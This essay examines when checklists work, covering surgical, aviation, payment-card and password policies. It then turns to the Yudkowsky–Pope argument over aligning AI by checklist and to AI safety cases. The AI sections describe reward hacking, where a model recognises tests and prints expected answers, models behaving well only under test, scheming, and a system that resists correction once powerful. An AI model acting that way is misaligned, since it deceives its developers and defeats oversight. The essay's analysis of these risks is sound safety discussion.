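The best-known surgical checklist comes from the World Health Organization (WHO) and has 19 items. The surgical team goes through it aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, for instance, confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and check that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. At the end, a nurse confirms that the count of sponges and needles is complete, so that nothing is left inside the patient.

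*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the introduction of this list at eight hospitals in eight countries. The researchers recorded the outcomes of operations for a few months beforehand, then those of new patients in the same operating rooms afterwards.

A much larger rollout followed in Canada. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used administrative records from 101 hospitals to compare the three months before the change with the three months after it.

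Neither study had a control group. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). A surgical team can't easily use a checklist for one patient and forget about it for the next, so the researchers chose a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the treatment, but in a random order. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart, and those still waiting served as the control group.

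In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations | 2,212 operations |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations | 3,083 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8%* | 0.71% to 0.65% | 1.6% to 1.0% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0%* | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 12.4%* |

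The studies defined and recorded complications differently, so the rates are comparable only within a column.

Other changes during the same period could have contributed to the improvement in the eight hospitals. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this, and argue that death rates don't normally fall so far so fast. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study. The improvement was similar with or without an observer in the room, but the teams knew about the study either way.

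Results from individual hospitals make it harder to say what helped. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57% after the hospitals adopted the checklist. At one hospital, the share was 94% both before and after, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The six steps can't explain that drop, but the introductions and briefings might, or it might be due to chance.

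The results at another hospital are easier to explain. None of its patients received all six steps in either period, but the share who got antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Antibiotics work whether or not the person giving them is thinking about their purpose, so people can follow this kind of step by rote.

### Why Ontario saw so little change

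Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Ontario and the eight hospitals. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death in Ontario runs from 0.80 to 1.03 times the odds before the checklist was introduced. This range allows for a reduction of up to a fifth but rules out anything close to the halving in the first study.

Ontario's patients had less to gain from checklists. About 61% had day surgery and a fifth had eye operations, so few would have died even without a checklist. In the 2009 study, too, the death rate at the four hospitals in rich countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that was not statistically significant.

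The hospitals may also have used the list poorly. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but the figures were self-reported to a ministry that published them. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted these figures in an editorial on the study. Ontario did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals had run an educational programme or other special intervention. In the other studies that found large benefits, apart from the eight-hospital study, hospitals had either trained teams extensively or used a much longer set of checklists.

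Some of the people who had introduced the checklist in Canada criticised the study's method in a piece for Longwoods, a Canadian health-care publisher, and feared that publishing the study would harm patients. But Michigan, like Ontario, had a large checklist programme that disappointed. Keystone Surgery did not reduce complications or deaths within 30 days, according to *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children’s Surgery* (Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, 2018).

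The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the checklist itself can prevent complications. The main result, a fall in the complication rate to 11.5%, covers only the 73% of operations in which the team completed all three parts. This could overstate the benefit, because teams may skip the checklist in the emergencies that go badly. The rate for all operations after the checklist was introduced was 12.4%, so the exclusions made little difference.

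The groups still differed, with orthopaedic operations making up 33% of the sample before the checklist and 55% afterwards. The effect remained after adjustment for specialty, urgency and patients' health. But the researchers didn't account for operations within a specialty being similar, and with only five specialties, this probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

Haugen and colleagues also report that a companion study did not find the improvement they had expected in the operating teams' safety culture. Complications fell anyway, so if both findings are right, a team can benefit from a checklist without first changing its attitude to safety.

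### Boxes ticked for steps that nobody did

Staff can record a checklist as complete without doing all the checks. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) compared the records of 142 operations at a children's hospital with what the teams actually did. The records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist due before the first cut, but observers found that teams carried out an average of four of the 13 items and that no team did all of them. Levy and colleagues blame the way the hospital had introduced and explained the list.

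Surgical teams show the same pattern. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, found that teams began the checklist in over 90% of operations, but the share who finished it varied widely. Teams were worst at the final stage, which comes when the operation is over and people want to leave. They performed it less than half the time.

Completing the whole checklist seems to matter. In *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, Mayer, Sevdalis and Rout studied five UK hospitals and found that the odds of a complication were more than 40% lower when the team completed the whole checklist, which happened in 62% of operations. Partial completion brought no benefit. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where deaths fell only among the 39% of patients whose teams had completed the list.

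These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit. When a patient is bleeding heavily, the patient is more likely to die and the team is less likely to stop and read a list. Teams that complete the list may also be more careful in general and do better for that reason. The results are consistent with the checklist working only when people really use it, but they don't prove that completing it saved the patients.

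Use can also fade quickly. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* reports that staff filled in a checklist for 89% of operations under general anaesthetic in May 2012, soon after their training, and for 18% in November. The researchers found 187 forms, of which only 40 were complete.

The decline can be reversed. ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised checklist adherence from 30% to 96% over two years. The staff adapted the list to their own work and explained what each item meant and how to carry it out. Until then, the hospital had expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had never specified their role.

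Some surgeons blame the list itself. *Checklist Implementation* (2018), by Patient Safety Solutions, includes comments from Roybal's study that checklists work only if they are short, that devotion to them is "a form of fetishism", and that computers should generate a separate list for each type of operation. Separate lists could leave out irrelevant items, which people soon learn to answer without thinking.

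A 2024 review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, covers research from 2009 to 2022 and includes only studies that report complications or deaths. It can show how often hospitals benefited, but it leaves out much of the research on whether teams performed the steps. Without that research, readers can't tell whether a checklist failed or the team didn't use it.

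### How flight crews use a checklist

Pilots have used checklists for much longer than surgeons have. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), a report for NASA, Degani and Wiener studied how airline crews use ordinary checklists for stages of a flight such as taxiing and landing. They interviewed pilots, watched crews at work and examined accident reports.

In one method of using a cockpit checklist, the crew first sets up the aircraft from memory, in a practised order. One pilot then reads out the checklist, and for each item the other pilot looks at the control or instrument and states its setting. This gives the crew a second chance to catch something they forgot.

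The value of that second chance depends on how independent it is:

P(wrong setting at take-off) = P(crew forgets) × P(check misses it, given that they forgot)

Suppose a crew forgets to set the flaps, the panels that give the wings extra lift, on one flight in 1,000. If the check misses one such omission in 100, the crew will take off with the wrong setting once in 100,000 flights. But if the pilot answers from memory instead of looking, the false belief that caused the omission will also produce the wrong answer. In the worst case, the check catches nothing and the rate goes back to one in 1,000. (These rates are only for illustration.)

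A pilot who has found the flaps correctly set hundreds of times may glance at the lever and see what they expect to see. Degani and Wiener also describe crews who ran several items together or recited the list without the card. They recommend that pilots state the actual setting instead of answering "set" or "checked", and touch or point to each control. They also recommend dividing long lists into short sections and announcing when each is complete, so that an interrupted crew can tell whether it finished.

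In August 1988, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed on take-off from Dallas–Fort Worth, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. In the cockpit recording of the checklist, one crew member called out "flaps" and another gave the normal answer for a correct setting, which includes reporting the green light that confirms it. Investigators concluded that the flaps were not extended. An alarm that should have warned the crew also failed.

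The crew had followed the form of the procedure and even stated a value, as Degani and Wiener recommend, so a precise answer doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the setting. They didn't lack knowledge either, since any airline pilot knows what flaps do. The checklist item is just "flaps", so the pilot must already know the right setting for the runway and the aircraft's weight.

### Security audits

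Companies that accept payment cards must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a long list of requirements set by a council that the card companies founded. Many online shops must also pass regular scans by an approved company. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested how strict these scans were. They built BuggyCart, a shopping site where they could switch on and off 35 vulnerabilities related to the standard, and submitted it to commercial scanners.

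None of the six scanners tested fully followed the council's own scanning guidelines, and scanning companies certified the site while it still had serious vulnerabilities. The researchers then built a simple scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites, 86% of which had at least one fault that should have disqualified them. This measures violations, so it doesn't show how many of the sites an attacker could have robbed.

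Shops choose and pay the company that scans them. A shop that only wants the certificate has little reason to choose a strict company, and a company that fails too many customers may lose them. This could explain some of the leniency, though the experiment didn't test it. The contractor Ami's team had in mind, who wants to get past a code scanner, has the same motive as such a shop.

A stricter audit would not catch everything, because the standards themselves have gaps. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues examined three American standards, covering tax records, payment cards and the electric grid. They found 148 problems of varying severity that could still arise at an organisation that did exactly what the standards required.

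Experts from organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of these problems. They confirmed 36 in their own organisations and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. The study relies on expert judgment and doesn't count actual break-ins. A good security team may do more than a standard requires, but compliance experts told the researchers that organisations commonly use the standards as literal checklists.

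When Stevens and colleagues tried to report the problems, they found no clearly defined process for doing so. An organisation that finds a fault in a standard may not know whom to tell, whereas a software company can issue a fix within days of learning of a vulnerability.

### Forced password changes

For decades, many organisations made everyone change their password every few months. The US Department of Defense's *Password Management Guideline* (1985) gives a reason for limiting the life of a password. It relates the chance that an attacker guesses a password to how long the password lasts:

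P = L × R / S

P is the chance of a correct guess during the password's lifetime, L is the lifetime, R is the number of guesses per day, and S is the number of possible passwords. Solving the formula for L gives the longest lifetime that keeps the risk acceptable, L = P × S / R.

Take passwords of eight random lower-case letters, so S is 26⁸, or about 209 billion. If an attacker can make ten guesses a minute at a login prompt, R is 14,400. An organisation that accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of a correct guess gets

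L = (209,000,000,000 / 100,000) / 14,400 ≈ 145 days.

The formula treats each lifetime separately, so it doesn't show how little password changes do to prevent guessing. Over ten lifetimes, an attacker who never repeats a guess has a 10 in 100,000 chance of guessing a password that stays the same. If the password changes after each lifetime, the chance is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰, which is almost identical. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) make a similar argument in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*. Changing a password mainly helps by locking out someone who already has the old one.

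Two assumptions behind the policy later failed. The first, built into the formula, was that an attacker guesses slowly at a login prompt. A thief with a stolen table of fast, unsalted hashes could try all 209 billion passwords in about two seconds at the earlier illustrative rate of 100 billion guesses per second, so no practical password lifetime would be short enough.

The 1985 guideline also recommended that computers generate the passwords, so each new password would be unrelated to the old one. Most organisations instead let people choose their own. Someone who has to replace `Autumn24!` and remember the new password may well choose `Autumn25!`.

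In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter measured how much this helps an attacker. They obtained the old password hashes of more than 7,700 former accounts at a university that had required a password change every three months. They cracked some of the passwords, then wrote a program that took one of a user's passwords and tried likely changes, such as increasing a number or replacing a letter with a symbol.

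For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew the old password could have guessed the next one in fewer than five attempts, which an ordinary login page would allow. With a copy of the hashes, the program could find the new password for 41% of the accounts within about three seconds each. The sample included only accounts with an earlier password that the researchers could crack, so it probably overrepresented people who chose weak passwords. However, attackers are also most likely to have these people's passwords.

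Even if changing a password locks a thief out, the change may come too late. Under a policy that requires a new password every 90 days, a thief who steals one on a random day has an average of 45 days to use it, long enough to copy every email in the account.

Rules about which characters a password must contain went wrong in a similar way. A nine-character password made of upper- and lower-case letters and digits has 62⁹ possible values, about 1.4 × 10¹⁶. But a person who would have chosen `password` tends to satisfy the rule with `Password1`. An attacker who expects a capital at the start and a digit at the end needs only ten guesses for each dictionary word. Bill Burr, who wrote the NIST guidance that helped spread these rules in the early 2000s, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of it.

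In 2017, NIST advised against making users include particular mixtures of characters in their passwords or change them periodically, and its login rules of July 2025 forbid both requirements. Login systems must still require a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password, which keeps the part of the old rule that had a purpose. They must also reject passwords that appear on a list of common or stolen ones.

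Other checklists still require regular password changes. Version 4.0 of the payment-card standard, from 2022, requires one every 90 days for accounts protected only by a password, unless the company continuously analyses the security of those accounts. A company that stops requiring scheduled changes, as NIST now requires federal agencies to do, can therefore fail a card audit.

### When people can follow a list by rote

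Someone who understands a safety measure can notice when the danger has changed, interpret a vague instruction, tell whether a step has worked, learn from mistakes, and imagine how an opponent would get around the measure. Someone who follows a checklist by rote does none of this, so the checklist can work only if the situation doesn't require these abilities or something else provides them. This suggests five conditions: the failures are known and stable, the users are trained, others can see whether a step is complete, mistakes produce feedback, and no opponent adapts to the checklist.

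The table gives a rough judgment of how far each case meets them. "Basic security" means routine measures such as installing updates.

| Case | Known, stable failures | Trained users | Visible completion | Feedback | No adapting opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight checklists | yes | yes | mostly | yes | yes |
| Surgery, eight hospitals | yes | yes | mostly | yes | yes |
| Surgery, Ontario | yes | yes | doubtful | weak | yes |
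| Card-security scans | partly | varies | poor | weak | no |
| Forced password changes | no | no | poor | almost none | no |
| Developers' cryptographic rules | mostly | often not | poor | almost none | no |
| Basic security | mostly | little needed | yes | some | partly |

A surgical checklist can fail even when no one is trying to defeat it. Ontario and the eight hospitals faced the same dangers, such as infection and bleeding, and both had trained surgeons and nurses. Their different results more likely came from differences in completion and feedback. In the eight hospitals, a full-time data collector at each site followed the cases, and the researchers told local leaders about deficiencies before introducing the list. In Ontario, the hospitals reported their own compliance, and Levy's study shows how misleading such reports can be. This explanation fits the results but isn't proven,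 since Ontario's patients also started with a much lower risk.

Individual surgeons also get too little feedback to correct themselves. If the checklist caused the whole fall in Ontario's death rate, from 0.71% to 0.65%, it prevented one death in about 1,700 operations. A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year and ignores the list would cause one extra death in about eight years, and couldn't tell it from the others because the difference is visible only across thousands of patients.

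Aviation has the same problem, because a pilot can recite the checklist for years without an accident. But airlines have safeguards that developers who use ECB mode lack: the other pilot hears each answer, an alarm should sound if the flaps are wrong, and investigators publish what they learn from crashes. On Flight 1141, the other pilot didn't catch the wrong answer and the alarm didn't sound.

Training matters less when a checklist leaves nothing to interpret. A phone that installs its own updates protects people who have never heard of the faults being fixed, and a well-designed cryptographic library does the same for developers. A vague item like "store passwords securely" requires more understanding from the reader. Hallett's team had developers write out the requirements first, but this helped only a little.

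Password expiry failed on nearly every condition, partly because attackers adapted and partly because users did too, by making the smallest change the computer would accept. In the same way, people filling in a checklist can undermine it even when nobody is attacking them, as when a merchant looks for a lenient scanner or a nurse ticks every box to satisfy a ministry.

Basic security checklists do help against attackers. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, asks organisations to adopt five kinds of measure, including firewalls and prompt updates. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) assessed the scheme against 200 known vulnerabilities and found that it countered most of them. The study considered attackers who use widely available tools over the internet. These attackers try the same methods on thousands of targets, and moving on often takes them less effort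 than studying one organisation's defences.

Codes sent by text message protect accounts less well when attackers put in more effort. In *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking* (2019), Thomas and Moscicki report Google's finding that these codes blocked all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, in which attackers send the same fake login page to many people, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. In a targeted attack, the attacker can, for example, trick the victim into passing on the code.

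A routine checklist can therefore be worthwhile against opponents who don't adapt to the individual target, but much less reliable against those who do. Researchers' checklists for testing machine-learning defences usually have to deal with opponents who adapt, because anyone attacking a published defence can read how it works. Checklists also need someone who understands them well enough to revise them. The expiry rule outlived its assumptions by decades, partly because the people who enforced it had the number of days but not the formula that had once justified it.

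## The argument over applying alignment techniques by checklist

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people who only follow rules can't make some systems safe, including advanced AI. An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, or for checking that it does. For example, developers can ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. If Yudkowsky is right, a company could apply every technique on a standard list and still release a dangerous system, much as an app can encrypt its users' passwords with a key that anyone can read.

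He set out his reasons in 2017 in two fictional dialogues between Coral, the security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet.

### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

In the dialogue on MIRI's website, Coral divides the skill of securing a system into two parts. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Deep security is the further skill of finding and removing the assumptions that the system's safety depends on.

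Suppose a programmer who worries that somebody will read the file of users' passwords encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. Amber thinks this is safer because the attacker now has to steal two things. Coral asks why not encrypt the key as well, and keep going until there are seven keys in seven places.

If an attacker had an independent 1 in 10 chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be 1 in 10 million. But the chances aren't independent:

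P(all seven) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(seventh, given the first six)

An attacker who has found one hidden key has probably found a way to read the whole disk. The chance of finding each remaining key is then close to 1, so seven keys protect the passwords little better than one. The extra code for hiding keys could also contain a bug that lets the attacker in.

If the server stores password hashes instead, its security no longer depends on nobody ever reading the file. It does depend on other assumptions, such as users not choosing `password`. Coral would still salt the hashes and restrict access to the file, but as extra defences, because the hashing should hold without them.

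She also discusses companies that sent emails from the made-up address donotreply@donotreply.com. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies, some of which included bank statements. An ordinary paranoid might have considered this attack and decided it was unlikely. Someone with deep security would have noticed the assumption that replies go nowhere and avoided relying on it, without having to estimate how likely an attack was.

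In *Security Mindset*, a short summary of the dialogues, Abram Demski points out that someone good at spotting flaws could go on patching a design forever. A secure system also needs a positive argument that it is secure, with few assumptions, each very certain.

Coral wants programmers to learn existing ideas like password hashing and to have a professional check their work. She doesn't expect every programmer to invent such ideas. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, she accepts that an ordinary paranoid could build a very simple internet-connected system by looking up the usual defences and using software that professionals have checked. One student in the Bonn experiments did much the same by calling Spring's password function.

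### Systems with no standard practice

Amber has invested in a start-up building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. When Amber worries that people could trick the drones into handing over money, he replies that of course nobody will program them to do that.

Nobody has built such drones before, so Mr Topaz has no tested practice to look up. Coral thinks that a project like this needs a founder with deep security, because an outside adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure. She also doubts that a few tips would help, and explains why with odds. If o is the odds of success, the probability of success is

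p = o / (1 + o)

Suppose good advice multiplies a project's odds of success by five. A project with a 15% chance would then have a 47% chance, because its odds would rise from about 0.18 to 0.88. Coral puts Mr Topaz's odds at one in a million, so the same advice would raise his chance from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. She made these numbers up, so they only illustrate her view that security measures help a project much more when it already has most of what it needs.

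Coral thinks the drones and a secure operating system are difficult for the same reason, which she calls optimisation pressure. As in the one-kilobyte example, something favours strange states that chance would almost never produce. A thief trying to fool the drones applies this pressure from outside. Coral says it can also come from inside the system, with no human enemy.

### The inference to AI

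Yudkowsky wrote the dialogues with AI in mind. His argument against aligning an AI system by checklist needs three premises:

1. Training an AI system, or the system itself, creates strong pressure towards states that its developers didn't intend.
2. The resulting failures can stay hidden in tests.
3. There is no mature body of practice for developers to look up.

Training is a kind of search, since it repeatedly adjusts a model in whatever direction raises its score. Suppose developers reward a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. A model that learns to recognise the tests and print the expected answers gets full marks. Because of this gap in the scoring, training reinforces the behaviour even though nobody has attacked the system. A capable AI system whose goals differed from its developers' could also search for ways around its restrictions.

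The faults in Amazon's and Apple's certificate checks show that ordinary testing can miss serious failures. Coral says companies commonly fix the bugs that affect many users and then ship the product, leaving the holes that appear only under pressure. An AI system that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only during the test.

To illustrate the lack of practice, Yudkowsky imagines in *AGI Ruin* a textbook of simple, robust methods from a hundred years in the future. He thinks people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but nobody has it. Cryptographers have exact definitions of security, such as the IND-CPA game, but alignment researchers have no equally exact and accepted definition of an AI system that pursues what its developers intend.

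If all three premises hold, developers who apply alignment techniques by rote are worse off than those who misuse AES, because a developer who chooses ECB can look up a better mode.

The dialogues support these premises with examples and analogies but no measurements. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* about a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, saying it relies on parables and vague theory. They have a stake in the dispute, since their critics say their work endangers the world, but the complaint applies to the dialogues too. Coral's main evidence that deep security is rare is that much of the internet is insecure, which could equally be because companies lose little when their security fails.

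Yudkowsky gives one example of what deep security might mean for AI. He was discussing how to keep a growing AI system from improving too far overnight without supervision, which the other person thought unlikely to happen. Yudkowsky replied that the design shouldn't depend on that guess, and that the system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself beyond a set limit until a programmer approves. The design then no longer assumes that improvement will be slow, but he acknowledges that the mechanism still has to work as intended.

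### Pope's objection

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that computer security is a poor guide to machine learning. He lists changes that models tolerate surprisingly well. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can record how training on a task changes a model's internal numbers, then add those changes to another copy. They can also double a model's size, and it usually still trains well.

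Small mistakes matter much more in cryptography. Pope's example is a salt, which a developer adds to a password before hashing it. If the developer attaches the salt to the finished hash instead, a thief can remove it.

If alignment techniques tolerate mistakes as well as the rest of machine learning does, someone who applies them without fully understanding them could often get a good result. But Pope's examples mostly concern how well a model performs its tasks. A model with two layers swapped may still answer questions correctly, just as an app in ECB mode still decrypts its data, but that doesn't show that the model's safeguards still work.

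Pope's other argument is that alignment techniques don't face adaptive opponents, as security defences do. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to the attacks that still work. But if an alignment technique gives an AI system acceptable values 99% of the time, the training process won't adapt to defeat it. Pope considers such a technique very close to a full solution.

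How close depends on what happens in the remaining 1%. If developers used the technique on 100 systems and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A 1% failure rate matters a great deal unless people can notice and contain one bad system. Developers would also need a way to know that the success rate was 99%, which is difficult if failures don't show up in tests.

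Coral partly answers Pope's point about opponents by saying that selection matters more than having an adversary. Even without an adversary, training can select for behaviour that exploits gaps in the developers' scoring. Elsewhere in the post, Pope advises developers not to reward AI systems for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use a learned reward and don't know exactly what it favours. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about how hard such gaps are to manage than about whether they exist.

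Pope accepts that some areas have real adversaries. Users try to trick deployed models into breaking their rules, and a badly misaligned AI could become an adversary itself. But he doesn't think the possibility of a future adversary makes today's research on values adversarial. He wants developers to avoid creating hostile systems, and notes that Yudkowsky wants the same but expects it to be much harder.

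Pope also thinks that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. A commenter on his post replies that it can help with teaching, where teachers must choose examples carefully so that students learn the right rule. The commenter adds that children come with their own ways of learning values from the people around them. An AI system might not learn from the same experience in the same way, so successful parenting is limited evidence about training AI.

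### Whether the two skills differ in kind

Amber suggests that hashing passwords is just a cleverer idea than hiding keys and doesn't involve a separate way of thinking. Coral replies that the categories may be fuzzy but the distinction remains.

Some readers sided with Amber. One commenter, who had taken a university course in computer security, said that the exam marks formed a single cluster, when there should have been two if some people had the talent and others lacked it. This is weak evidence, because an exam on taught material may not measure deep security at all. The commenter also defended lists of security principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs, because reading such a list with examples could help people think of flaws they would otherwise miss.

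If the skills differ only in degree, companies have a better chance of teaching them. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* describes a medical equipment company that put an ordinary developer in charge of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could tell good consultants from bad ones and hire real experts. This is one person's anecdote, but it contradicts Coral's claim that organisations without the skill can seldom recognise it in others. It also fits what Votipka's team suggests, that the variety of vulnerabilities a person has seen matters more than years of programming.

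### Learning by trial and error

Engineers in most fields develop good practice by making and correcting mistakes, and alignment researchers might do the same. Pope expects that applying current techniques to new kinds of AI will mostly pose "ordinary engineering challenges". He notes that past advances have worked well with existing alignment techniques and expects progress to be fairly smooth. If so, developers could improve their methods on each generation of systems before the next one arrives.

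Coral agrees that fixing bugs as they appear can be the right decision when a product handles no money or valuable data and can't hurt anyone. Another commenter on the drone dialogue extends the point to banks, which lose money to fraud every year but would spend more than they saved if they did everything security experts recommend.

Trial and error works best when failures are visible and survivable, and when early failures resemble later ones. A plane crash is visible, unlike the use of ECB mode in encryption. Chatbot misbehaviour that users notice is closer to the plane crash, and developers can correct it. A system that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction would give no such warning. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely this is, and evidence from cryptographic software can't settle it.

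One reader proposed speeding up the learning by offering cash prizes to people who attack a test version of the drones. Another replied that companies with such schemes often refuse to pay for faults that don't look serious to the person in charge. The attackers may understand a fault, but somebody at the company has to recognise why it matters.

### Safety cases

A checklist records whether developers have carried out a measure, but a safety case also requires them to explain why the measure makes the system safe. A safety case is a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists car-making, healthcare and high-rise construction among the industries that use them.

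*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts that a safety case for an advanced AI system should have. The table shows how they might look for a model that could help with cyberattacks.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Objective | The model must not enable an amateur to carry out a damaging cyberattack. |
| Argument | The model lacks the necessary skills. |
| Evidence | The model failed tests of those skills, even after experts tried to draw them out. |
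| Scope | The case covers this version, with these tools, for customers of this service. |

Writing out the case like this exposes its weak point, the assumption that the experts would have found the skills if the model had them. A company that only ticked a box marked "tested for cyber skills" might never have noticed that it was relying on this assumption.

Yudkowsky gives similar advice, though Coral calls it "screwy" and says it probably won't work. She tells Amber to write down the story of why a system is safe, then ask whether she believes each factual assumption in it. Amber begins with the assumption that the login system keeps attackers out. Coral rejects this because it assumes success without giving the facts that would produce it. She wants something more like this:

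- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, so guessing it is as hard as guessing a random choice from 2⁵⁰ possibilities.
- No attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

Since 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, a trillion guesses would find a particular password about once in 1,100 attempts. Coral then breaks the limit of a trillion into further assumptions. The system accepts one guess per second on each connection, the attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections, and the attack lasts less than a month. That allows at most

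300,000 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 31 ≈ 804 billion guesses.

Anyone can now see that the story might fail because it depends on the attacker having to use the login page. The formula behind forced password changes relied on the same assumption.

Both methods make assumptions explicit, but their aims differ. With a safety case, a developer usually has to persuade someone else, such as a regulator or the executive who decides on a release. Coral wants Amber to question her own beliefs and, where possible, redesign the system so that it depends on fewer of them. A safety case could meet every formal requirement and still rest on dozens of doubtful assumptions.

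Neither method supplies knowledge that the writer lacks, which may also be why written specifications helped so little in the experiment by Hallett's team.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives developers a checklist of possible objections to their own argument. One question is whether they have looked for evidence against their safety claim. As an example of a good answer, the paper describes developers who become less confident in a method for drawing out hidden abilities after reading a well-argued but barely cited study. The question is useful to developers who look for such a study, but others can answer "yes" without looking.

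*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers found important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field and not to any failing peculiar to DeepMind, which supports the premise that alignment has no mature practice yet. The review is also a reason to make safety arguments explicit, since outsiders would have found it harder to criticise one that DeepMind had never written down.

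### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturers had finished a safety case for it the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the company responsible, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included the risk of a fire around the hot pipe, according to an extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE still gave the impression at handover meetings that it had finished the job.

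In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that officials signed off the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In effect, they were relying on a functional test. Thousands of flights showed the aircraft could fly, but not what would happen when leaking fuel reached the pipe. Because they already believed the aircraft was safe, they treated the safety case as paperwork.

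Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Authors argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it dangerous. Some cases followed such a mechanical format that consultants had their secretaries prepare them. Auditors checked the process more than the substance. A former railway inspector had already complained, at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

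Even so, the Review didn't reject the method. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, it concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. That is plausible, since the hazard was already on BAE's list, but the judgment was made in hindsight, and one accident can't show how often safety cases prevent others.

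Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter, writing them with the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that authors would stop assuming the equipment was safe. In a speech that Judiciary UK published as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The British military still uses safety cases, and its manual for aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

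Haddon-Cave's advice to take the writing of safety cases away from industry is harder to apply to AI. The Nimrod's manufacturer wrote the safety case, but the air force had the experience of flying the aircraft. An AI company often both builds a model and runs it, so its staff know the most about the risks and have the most to gain from concluding that the model is safe. The reviewers of DeepMind's case expect outside review to counter this bias. Haddon-Cave likewise agrees with Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that a safety case needs one person with the skill to develop it and another with the skill to challenge it.

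## Published machine-learning defences tested again

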